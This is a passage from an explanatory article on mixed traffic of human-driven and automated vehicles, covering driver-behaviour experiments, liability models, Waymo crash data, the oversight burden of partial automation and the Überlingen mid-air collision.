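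The 6% figure also assumes a single lane with evenly spaced automated cars. If the same number were scattered at random, more than a third of the lines of human drivers between them would have more than 16 drivers, and disturbances could grow for longer before an automated car absorbed them. The calculation also assumes that all human drivers are identical and respond to an automated car as they would to any other, which experiments with real drivers can test.

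## How human drivers behave around automated cars

Real drivers, unlike simulated ones, can adapt to automated cars. Furth expected this to make mixed encounters safer. But drivers could also learn that automated cars leave large gaps and brake reliably, and start cutting in front of them. In the encounter formula, r_HM would then rise with the automation share, and harm could peak at an intermediate share even though a simulation with drivers whose behavior is fixed shows no peak.

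### Two simulator experiments

The most direct test is *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), in which 36 people drove in a simulator where 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the cars were automated. The automated cars drove defensively. The researchers distinguished aggressive, moderate and defensive drivers, and measured how often people turned left without yielding and how much distance they kept from surrounding vehicles when changing lanes.

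As the share of automated cars rose, aggressive drivers took more liberties in both situations. Moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did so in neither. The danger of an encounter between a human driver and an automated car may therefore depend on who is still driving, and nobody knows whether aggressive drivers will be the ones who choose to keep driving.

With 36 people and three driving styles, each group averaged about a dozen people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on defensive drivers. It also measured only the liberties drivers took, not crashes. Turning in front of a car that always brakes may be rude but fairly safe. It becomes dangerous if the driver mistakes a human-driven car for an automated one, or starts turning in front of human-driven cars out of habit.

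*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* seems to point the other way. In the experiment, 63 people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove trips of about eight minutes on a simulated motorway, where automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other vehicles. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when the share of automated trucks was 20%, and 18.1% when it was 80%.

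As trucks became more common, drivers spent less of their following time at short gaps, mainly because they were more often behind a truck. They kept short gaps 28% of the time when following a car, but only 13% of the time when following a truck. The share of following time spent behind trucks rose from 8% to 48%. The gaps drivers kept behind either type of vehicle did not change significantly.

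If we hold the two rates fixed at 28% and 13%, the change in who follows whom lowers the overall figure from about 27% to 21%, or roughly 6 of the 10 percentage points. The rest came from somewhat longer gaps behind both cars and trucks at high shares, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The trucks differed from the cars in size as well as in automation, so the experiment can't isolate how people respond to automation. The trucks' target gap when driving in groups was also 3 seconds, so people had no example of close following to copy. In earlier simulator studies that the researchers cite, drivers left shorter gaps near closely spaced groups of automated vehicles and as the share of automated vehicles rose.

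Longer gaps didn't reduce near-misses either. Drivers had about 3 rear-end conflicts per 100 km at every share of automated cars, mostly because they closed in fast on a slower vehicle near a slip road. The simulator recorded a collision in 44% of these conflicts, or roughly one every 60 km. People clearly drive differently when they can't get hurt, and that applies to the 36-driver experiment too.

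Drivers' ratings of their workload also stayed about the same as the share of automated cars rose, but these ratings don't measure the burden on anyone overseeing the road. Lasting differences between drivers accounted for more than half of the variation in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions accounted for at most a tenth. This fits with the other experiment, in which driving style was important.

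Both experiments can be right, because they measured different behaviour. A driver gains little from the caution of a truck ahead, but can save a few seconds when turning left or squeezing into a lane by assuming that the other car will give way. Exploitation should therefore occur mainly where drivers have to settle who goes first.

### Encounters recorded on real streets

In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared encounters between two human drivers with encounters between a human driver and an automated car. They studied junctions that had no traffic lights and gave all approaches equal right of way, using data that Waymo and Lyft had collected with their automated cars. The Waymo data cover about 570 hours of driving in six cities, and the Lyft data more than 1,000 hours in Palo Alto.

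One measure is how hard the second car must brake to avoid a collision. If it travels at speed v and is a distance d from the point where the paths meet, the required deceleration is v²/(2d). At 10 metres per second, a car 20 metres away must brake at a gentle 2.5 m/s², while a car 10 metres away must brake hard, at 5 m/s². Another measure, the time advantage, compares when the two cars would arrive if both kept their current speed. Researchers can use it to identify human drivers who accelerate to get ahead of an automated car.

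The automated cars kept larger safety margins than human drivers did. Rahmani and colleagues concluded that this caution could create situations that human drivers didn't expect and that might therefore be unsafe. However, people tended to behave more consistently when they encountered an automated car than when they encountered another human driver.

The variance formula in the first section treats the variability of human drivers as fixed. If people drive more consistently around automated cars, a mixed road is more predictable than the formula implies, and so easier to oversee, even if the cars sometimes surprise them. But Waymo's and Lyft's cars behaved noticeably differently from each other, so a driver who has learned what to expect from one company's cars may be wrong about another's.

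Other field studies have had mixed results on whether people exploit automated cars. Rahmani and colleagues describe a test in Texas in which people followed an automated Chevrolet more closely than a human-driven car. In a Dutch experiment, drivers sometimes merged abruptly in front of a car they took to be automated. Zhao's team found that only people who trusted the technology followed an automated car more closely. Ma and Zhang found that only aggressive and moderate drivers behaved more aggressively around automated cars, much as in the 36-driver experiment.

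Jiao's team doubts that recordings from automated cars can settle how human drivers behave around them, partly because each car records only the traffic around it. Even the recorded encounters between two human drivers took place near an automated car. Automated cars were also rare on these streets, so the recordings show how people treat an unusual vehicle, and people may treat one they meet every few seconds differently.

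### Why people may take less care around careful machines

In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else reduces the consequences of carelessness. The game-theoretic model by Di and colleagues shows how this could happen on the road.

The manufacturer moves first. It chooses how good its cars' sensors are, which sets their level of care, c_A. Each human driver then chooses a level of care, c_H, knowing whether the other car is automated. Care takes effort, but it lowers both the risk of a crash and the part of the loss that the driver would have to pay. In the numerical version of the model, the probability of a crash in a mixed encounter is

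P = 1 / (10c_A + 10c_H + 1).

Suppose a driver considers raising their care from 0.5 to 0.6. If the automated car's care is also 0.5, the extra effort lowers the crash probability from 9.1% to 8.3%. If the automated car's care is 1.5, the same effort lowers it only from 4.8% to 4.5%. The driver gets less than a third as much safety for the same effort, so it makes sense to make less effort.

In the base version of the model, the manufacturer buys better sensors as the automation share rises to about 70%, because its cars are involved in more and more crashes. Human drivers respond by taking less care around those cars. Above 70%, the cost of sensors outweighs the remaining crash losses, so the manufacturer spends slightly less on them and human drivers become slightly more careful again. Human drivers take the same care around each other at every automation share, and more than they take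 around automated cars.

Even so, mixed encounters become safer up to a share of 70%, because the formula adds the driver's care to the machine's. In the example, raising the machine's care from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the crash probability from 9.1% to 4.8%. If the driver then took no care, the probability would rise only to 6.3%.

The model's prediction that total crashes fall as the share of automated cars rises depends partly on those cars being able to compensate for almost any human behaviour. At a real junction, someone may turn across the path of a car that is too close to stop, and better sensors can't make up for that.

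The result from Di and colleagues also depends on the assumption that a person who gets used to cutting in front of automated cars is just as careful as before around other people. If the habit carried over, r_HH would rise along with r_HM, and people would be harmed in encounters that involve no automated car.

### How liability changes the incentive

The law can push back against moral hazard by making careless drivers pay more. In the same model, the human driver's share of the loss from a mixed crash is

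(k / c_H) / (k / c_H + 1 / c_A),

where k is the legal standard of care for people divided by the standard for automated cars. Take a driver with a care level of 0.5 and an automated car with 1.5. Under equal standards, where k is 1, the driver pays 75% of the loss. If k is 5, the driver pays 94%, and if k is 0.2, only 38%. In the model, setting k at 0.2 produces careful machines and careless people.

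As the share of automated cars rises, a lawmaker who wants to minimise the combined cost of crashes and precautions becomes less strict with human drivers relative to the manufacturer. The lawmaker is stricter with human drivers when fewer than half the cars are automated, and stricter with the manufacturer after that. When fewer than half are automated, this policy leads to slightly more crashes than equal standards would, because the lawmaker is also trying to save on precautions.

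*Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2023) examines a different effect of liability: how it changes the number of automated cars people buy. The model leaves out how carefully people drive. A policymaker decides what fraction of the damage caused by automated cars the manufacturer must pay, and owners pay the rest. The manufacturer then chooses a price and a level of safety, and buyers choose between an automated and an ordinary car. The model therefore determines the share of automated cars, whereas Di and colleagues mostly set it in advance.

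When the manufacturer pays a larger share of crash damages, it makes its cars safer but also more expensive. Buyers don't fully value being freed from liability, because insurance or a lack of money already shields them from part of it. The price rises by more than they are willing to pay for the change, so fewer automated cars sell. Full manufacturer liability is best when safety is expensive to improve. When it is cheap to improve, the cars are already safe, so the lost sales matter more and the best policy is no manufacturer liability.

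In the examples that Dawid and colleagues plot, raising the manufacturer's liability from almost nothing to almost everything changes the number of accidents by less than half a percent. A difference that small should not decide which extreme a legislature chooses.

They also find that, beyond a certain point, making automated cars safer reduces demand for them. A safer automated car protects even people who drive themselves, because it can avoid some of the crashes they would have caused, and this makes an ordinary car more attractive. Safer automated cars could therefore prolong the mixed period.

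In the model, harm can peak at an intermediate share of automated cars only if the manufacturer spends little on safety. In the numerical examples, the manufacturer invests enough to make mixed encounters about 18–29% less risky than encounters between two human drivers, and at those levels accidents fall as the share rises. Both models thus predict fewer crashes with more automated cars, as long as the manufacturer has good reason to invest in safety.

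### The crash record of robotaxis

We can check this against real crashes involving robotaxis. As long as robotaxis are rare, almost every car they meet has a human driver. So if we leave aside crashes that involve no other car, a robotaxi's crash rate per mile divided by the rate for human drivers is a rough estimate of r_HM/r_HH. With fixed rates, this ratio has to be above 1 for there to be an intermediate peak.

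The main outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

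The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The improvement is smaller when the human is behind, as we would expect, because the car behind usually has the better chance of avoiding the crash. But if cautious robotaxis regularly surprised the people following them, we would expect them to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. There may be local exceptions. ScienceBlog reported on an earlier analysis, covering driving up to January 2025, in which other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind slightly more often than the human benchmark in Phoenix.

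Waymo's own figures are newer and cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of Waymo crashes that caused any injury with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance, whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
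| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo had 115 crashes across the three two-vehicle types in the table, 82% fewer than the 641 expected from human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo also had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

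Intersections, where exploitation of automated cars should show up, have one of the largest reductions in crashes. Injuries to pedestrians are also far below the human benchmark, despite a prediction cited by Di and colleagues that people would step into the road because they trust automated cars to stop. This doesn't prove that drivers and pedestrians never take advantage of the cars, but if they do, the cars have mostly avoided crashes.

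The reliability of these numbers depends on the benchmark. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without this last correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

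The independent estimate of 81% is close to Waymo's, although both rely on crash reports that Waymo must file with the federal regulator. Results vary more between cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives a reduction in crashes of only 35% for San Francisco and an increase of 4% for Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later figures show injury crashes reduced by 90% in San Francisco and 84% in Austin, but they use a different benchmark and leave out minor crashes.

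The comparison also omits indirect harms, which matter especially in mixed traffic. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a robotaxi stops unexpectedly and two human-driven cars behind it collide with each other, that crash isn't counted. Crash rates also don't capture a fleet-wide stoppage that blocks streets without injuring anyone.

The biggest limitation of the IIHS comparison is that driverless cars were so rare. According to Claims Journal, it covered 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones, or about one driverless mile for every 4,400 human miles. It therefore provides almost no evidence about encounters between two automated cars, or about people who have spent years surrounded by cars that always give way.

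We can use the encounter formula to estimate how much more dangerous human drivers would have to become around automated cars to make a half-automated road more dangerous than an all-human one. With r_HH at 10 and r_MM at 2, as in the first section, a 68% lower crash rate puts r_HM at about 3.2. It would have to exceed 14, more than four times its current value. Nothing in the experiments suggests a change that large, so a peak in crashes is unlikely for cars as safe as Waymo's, though less safe cars could still produce one.

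Fewer crashes don't necessarily mean less work for whoever monitors them. The IIHS researchers had to classify written crash descriptions by hand to find out who struck whom. They analysed 736 reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and concluded that this method is unsustainable as fleets and the number of incidents grow. But this part of the work grows with the number of reports, whether or not people and machines share the road. Better data collection could remove much of it, whatever the share of automated cars.

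## Cars whose drivers must supervise the automation

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but most cars with automation today still have one, who remains responsible and must watch the road while the system drives. The encounter formula doesn't cover this shared task. The driver is also the overseer, so researchers can study the oversight burden directly by measuring the driver's workload.

### What automation leaves for people to do

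Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants and cockpits, is the classic account of the problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which are often the easy ones. The operator does whatever is left and also has to watch the machine. Both tasks are hard for someone who no longer does the automated parts.

Taking over from the automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

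Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over quickly can act only on what Bainbridge calls "minimum information". Employees who join a customer's chat late have the same problem.

Even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person can't check those decisions as the computer makes them.

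Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. This suggests that one part of the burden, keeping overseers skilled, peaks at an intermediate level of automation, because it grows as automation improves and disappears only when nobody has to take over. Bainbridge argued for this from studies of operators but didn't measure it. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies Bainbridge described persisted in the fields it examined, even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

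Bainbridge's remedies included simulator practice and a short period of manual control in every shift. But she thought only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that unfold within a few seconds, as many do on the road.

### A missed red light, second by second

Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and its automated system has failed to detect the light. The car normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², so it should start braking 37.5 metres before the line.

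Until the car reaches that point, the driver cannot know that anything is wrong. Over the next second the car fails to slow down, and the driver wonders whether it is braking late or not at all. By then the line is 22.5 metres away, and stopping would require hard but possible braking at 5 m/s². The driver needs another second to decide and press the pedal. With 7.5 metres left, stopping would require 15 m/s², far more than an ordinary car can manage, so the car enters the junction on red.

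The driver in this example was watching the road the whole time. Someone driving manually would have started braking at 37.5 metres, because they wouldn't have had to guess whether the car was going to stop. A supervisor could avoid the delay by braking whenever the car seems slightly late, but would then often intervene when the car was about to stop anyway. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

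Research cited in *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* found that drivers who are looking elsewhere typically take three to five seconds to regain awareness of the situation. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the car travels 90 to 150 metres in that time. A warning can prompt them to look up earlier, but a system that hasn't detected a red light can't warn them about it.

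### How drivers supervise in practice

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with driver-supervised automation. It expresses the differences on a common scale, on which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, with an effect of 0.51. The evidence that they also did more side tasks, such as texting, is weaker. The overall effect was 0.28, but it came mostly from three simulator experiments. In studies on real roads it was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance.

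Supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it (a difference of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15), although drivers watched the road less when supervising. The driver's workload therefore seems to stay level under partial automation and drop only under full automation, which would remove it entirely. The trainee air traffic controllers' difficulty ratings followed much the same pattern.

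The results behind this average partly disagree. Tests of reaction time suggested a slightly higher workload under automation, though Vasta and Biondi note that boredom can also slow reactions. In one study they describe, only drivers with experience of the automation found supervising less demanding than driving. In another, workload fell when researchers told drivers to use the automation, but not when drivers could choose for themselves. That was also the only study without an experimenter in the car, and drivers may well watch the road more carefully when an experimenter is present.

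### What crash investigations can show

Cars have run red lights while their drivers were supposed to be supervising. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), announced an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a system that drivers must supervise despite its name. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reported crashes, a Tesla using the system entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

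NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into incidents involving Teslas and driver-assistance systems, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at high speed with an automated driving feature in use, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described further deaths in crashes for which federal records listed either system as engaged. NHTSA had redacted parts of those records, which limits what outsiders can learn.

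The failures also vary, so a supervisor has to be ready for a car to brake for no reason as well as to fail to brake when it should. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes cars that had come to a complete stop on freeways before the impact.

None of this shows whether driver-supervised systems cause more crashes than they prevent. Investigation counts aren't crash rates, and to judge the systems' effect we would need to know how many miles people drive with them on and how often similar drivers crash on the same roads without them. Insurance claims could show whether cars equipped with a system crash less than the same model without it, but not normally whether the system was on at the time.

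It can also be unclear who was in control. In July 2026, National Transportation Safety Board investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). When a driver takes over just before an impact, attributing the crash to either the driver or the system could hide a failure by the other. This problem doesn't arise when a car has no automation or no driver, so partial automation makes oversight harder in this respect, regardless of its effect on the number of crashes.

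### When one takeover triggers others

When a driver takes over and leaves a longer gap than the automation did, the disturbance can lead drivers behind to take over too. *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions* represents this chain reaction mathematically.

In the model, a switchable car changes mode more or less readily depending on whether a person or a machine is driving the car ahead, which the researchers assume is a random draw from the traffic. Before each switch, the car stays in its old mode for 3 seconds while the system checks that the driver is ready or that the road is suitable. Because of this delay, the chance of a switch depends on how long the car has been waiting. An ordinary Markov chain can't represent this, so the researchers use a semi-Markov model, which tracks the waiting time.

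At 10 metres per second, the model's automated cars follow each other at intervals of 1.5 seconds and its manual cars at intervals of 2.2 seconds. A lane's throughput, the number of cars that pass a point in an hour, can therefore reach about 2,400 if all the cars are automated and about 1,640 if none are.

In the model's congested scenario, a car in manual mode starts switching to automation after 10 seconds on average, and a car in automated mode starts switching back after 2. Adding the 3-second delays gives 13 seconds in manual mode for every 5 in automated mode, so about 28% of the switchable cars are automated at any moment. This assumes the car ahead doesn't affect when a car switches.

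Now suppose the rates depend on the car ahead. For example, drivers might take over at a rate of 0.9 per second behind a manual car and 0.1 behind an automated one, and return to automation at rates of 0.01 and 0.19 respectively. The simple averages of these rates are the same as before, but only about 8% of the switchable cars now remain automated, because each takeover makes the driver behind more likely to take over. If a fifth of all cars are permanently manual, the lane carries about 90 fewer cars an hour.

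The researchers found a loss of similar size when they put recorded speeds from American highways into the model. The largest difference was about 100 cars an hour per lane, or roughly 6% of the flow in the example. In free-flowing traffic, the chain reaction can reverse, so that automated cars encourage the drivers behind them to switch to automation. The gain is smaller because the permanently manual cars still keep long gaps.

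These results show that such a chain reaction is possible, but not that it is common. The researchers assumed the switching rates because they lacked data to estimate them. In the congested scenario, cars change mode about every 9 seconds, which few real drivers would tolerate. The model also covers only throughput, so we can't use it to judge whether the takeovers cause crashes or make the traffic harder to oversee.

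In the model's congested scenario, the range of throughput fluctuations was 47 cars an hour when 80% of cars were permanently manual, 92 when half were, and 120 when 20% were. The model suggests that fluctuations keep growing as more cars can switch, rather than peaking at an even mixture of the two kinds of car, and would disappear only if drivers stopped taking over.

### Robot cars and taking turns

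Assistance can also change how drivers treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet. The two players in each pair started at opposite ends of a single-lane road and played ten rounds. Players earned more the faster they reached the other end, up to $1.50 per round. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a player's speed by 75%, but if neither player gave way, the cars crashed.

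This is the game of chicken. Suppose driving straight earns b and giving way costs c. If both players always swerve, each earns 2(b − c) over two rounds. If they take turns, each earns b + (b − c), which is c more. Pairs therefore have a reason to get into the habit of taking turns.

In the main experiment, pairs had no assistance, automatic braking, automatic steering or both. The braking system stopped the car once before an obstacle, and the steering system swerved off the road at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Each combination had 15 pairs, and the table gives the share of rounds in which players were taking turns.

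| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave players more time to work out who should go first. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which exactly one player gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. Automatic steering cut that share to 4.7%. Because the steering would prevent a head-on crash, driving straight was never worse than giving way, so players sped towards each other and let both cars swerve.

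Automatic steering succeeded by the usual measures. It reduced collisions and, among pairs who could send messages, raised average earnings from about 56 to 65 cents per round. Even pairs who took turns successfully earned less than pairs with automatic steering. The loss of turn-taking lowered earnings only when pairs had both systems. The automatic stop and slow swerve then took so long that alternating would have earned the most, but players rarely did it.

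Another 30 pairs had automatic steering for only half the game. Players quickly stopped giving way when it came on after five rounds, but they didn't start giving way significantly more often when it went off after five rounds. The groups, of 15 pairs each, may have been too small to detect a partial return to giving way, but the result suggests that people may carry habits from assisted driving into manual driving. If they do, r_HH, the risk between two human drivers, would change as automation spread.

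Drivers rarely meet the same stranger ten times in a row, so the experiment resembles driving in a quiet neighbourhood more than on a motorway. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. More realistic settings encouraged communication and turn-taking, but automatic steering outweighed that effect.

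### Better routine performance, worse rescues

The success of automatic steering fits a pattern found across 18 experiments in fields such as aviation and process control. People and machines together did routine work better the more the machine did. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance averaged about 0.5, where 1 would mean that every increase in automation helped. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, they tended to do worse the more automated it had been, with a correlation of about −0.3. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex real systems, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

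These findings are compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because the driver and the automation together can perform better while the automation works, even as drivers get worse at stepping in when it fails. Whether partial automation does more harm overall depends on how often the system fails and what share of those failures the driver misses. Multiplying the two gives the number of uncorrected failures, as in this invented example.

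| System | Failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Uncorrected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Improved | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Very reliable | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| No supervisor | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

The improved system fails a tenth as often as the basic one, but its driver misses twenty times as large a share of the failures, so uncorrected failures double. Harm then peaks at an intermediate degree of automation. If the driver missed only 0.5% of the improved system's failures, there would be no peak. Drivers can't miss more than 100% of failures, so improvements in reliability must eventually reduce harm.

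To assess a real system, a regulator would need to know how often drivers intervene in time to prevent a crash and how often they fail to. Crash investigations can't show how often drivers succeed, because those cases don't end in a crash.

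## The Überlingen air collision, where a controller and a machine gave opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a working system that orders crews to climb or descend to avoid a collision. An air traffic controller had told one crew to do the opposite of what its system ordered, and the crew obeyed the controller. Flight recorders and radio tapes captured this conflict almost second by second, whereas car crashes rarely leave a clear record of who was in control.

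### One controller at two workstations

The passenger jet, a Tupolev Tu-154M, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The cargo plane, a Boeing 757 with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were over Germany, in airspace managed by a control centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German investigation agency BFU, describes conditions at the centre.

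Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other worked at two workstations with separate radio frequencies, rolling his chair between them. He was guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from one and handling the Tupolev and the Boeing from the other. Because technicians were modifying the computers, the visual conflict alert was off and the main telephone lines had been disconnected. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup telephone, which had a fault.

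The Tupolev and the Boeing were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet for more than five minutes. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alarm about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller they couldn't reach.

### The last 50 seconds

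Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It first warns a crew about nearby traffic and then, if a collision still threatens, orders the crew to climb or descend.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft began to descend. |
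| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend. |
| 22 | TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster, and its crew did. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller didn't hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster, but it kept descending. |
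| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

The pilot flying the Tupolev seems to have wavered. Six seconds after the order to climb, he pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was approaching from the left.

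The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS had ordered them to climb.

### Why both crews must obey the same authority

TCAS works without equipment on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates their distance from the time the reply takes and reads their altitude from the reply. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the aircraft are closest. At cruising height, it issues a warning when 48 seconds remain and an order when 35 remain. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one orders its crew to climb and the other orders its crew to descend.

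The system assumes that pilots react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 36 seconds left, including five to react and about three to build up vertical speed, each aircraft could have moved about 740 feet, so the two would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart. If the Boeing had descended while the Tupolev stayed level, the gap would still have been about 740 feet. Both descended at similar rates, so the gap stayed close to zero. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that the first orders would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

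The controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time it hit the Boeing, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed level, although the instruction came too late to guarantee the prescribed separation.

A simple model shows why mixed authority is dangerous. Suppose the controller and TCAS have opposite plans for separating two aircraft, and each crew independently follows TCAS with probability q and the controller otherwise. If both crews follow the same authority, they move apart. They follow different ones with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5, 18% when q is 0.9, and zero when q is 0 or 1. This is the same formula as for mixed encounters, with q in place of the automation share.

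The model applies only when the two plans conflict, which is rare. Both aircraft at Überlingen had human pilots and the same collision-avoidance system, so the accident wasn't an encounter between a human-piloted aircraft and an automated one.

Better software can make TCAS less dependent on both crews obeying it. The version on both aircraft could reverse its orders if circumstances changed, but it didn't do so while the aircraft descended together at almost the same height. EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the orders, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new order.

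### What the controller couldn't see

TCAS had a data link that could have shown controllers its orders, but nobody had activated it, so the controller depended on a radio report from one of the crews. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS ordered it, but he missed the call. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it could show the descent only after a delay.

Under the rules, once an aircraft left its assigned height on a TCAS order, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre. Responsibility therefore shifted within seconds of the Boeing starting its descent, much as in a handover between a car and its driver, but the controller had no way of knowing. He repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, unaware that it contradicted a TCAS order.

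A fully staffed centre with working telephones would probably have separated the aircraft minutes earlier, and the staffing and telephone failures would have been dangerous without TCAS too. But even a well-rested controller with good equipment couldn't have seen the orders TCAS gave the pilots, because it had been added as a second authority without a way to show controllers its orders.

The crews' instructions were also inconsistent. The manufacturer's guide said pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicted with air traffic control. The Tupolev's operations manual called TCAS an additional aid and described obeying the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned against such manoeuvres but left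 pilots free to use their best judgement.

The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS but never practised responding to it in a simulator. According to their airline, they had never received a TCAS alert in flight. They had to choose between following an unfamiliar device and obeying a controller who was urgently telling them to descend, which they had already started to do.

### The warning from Japan

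A very similar conflict had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines jets, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, and told the 747 to descend when he meant to instruct the DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747 dived suddenly to avoid a collision, which injured about 100 people, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

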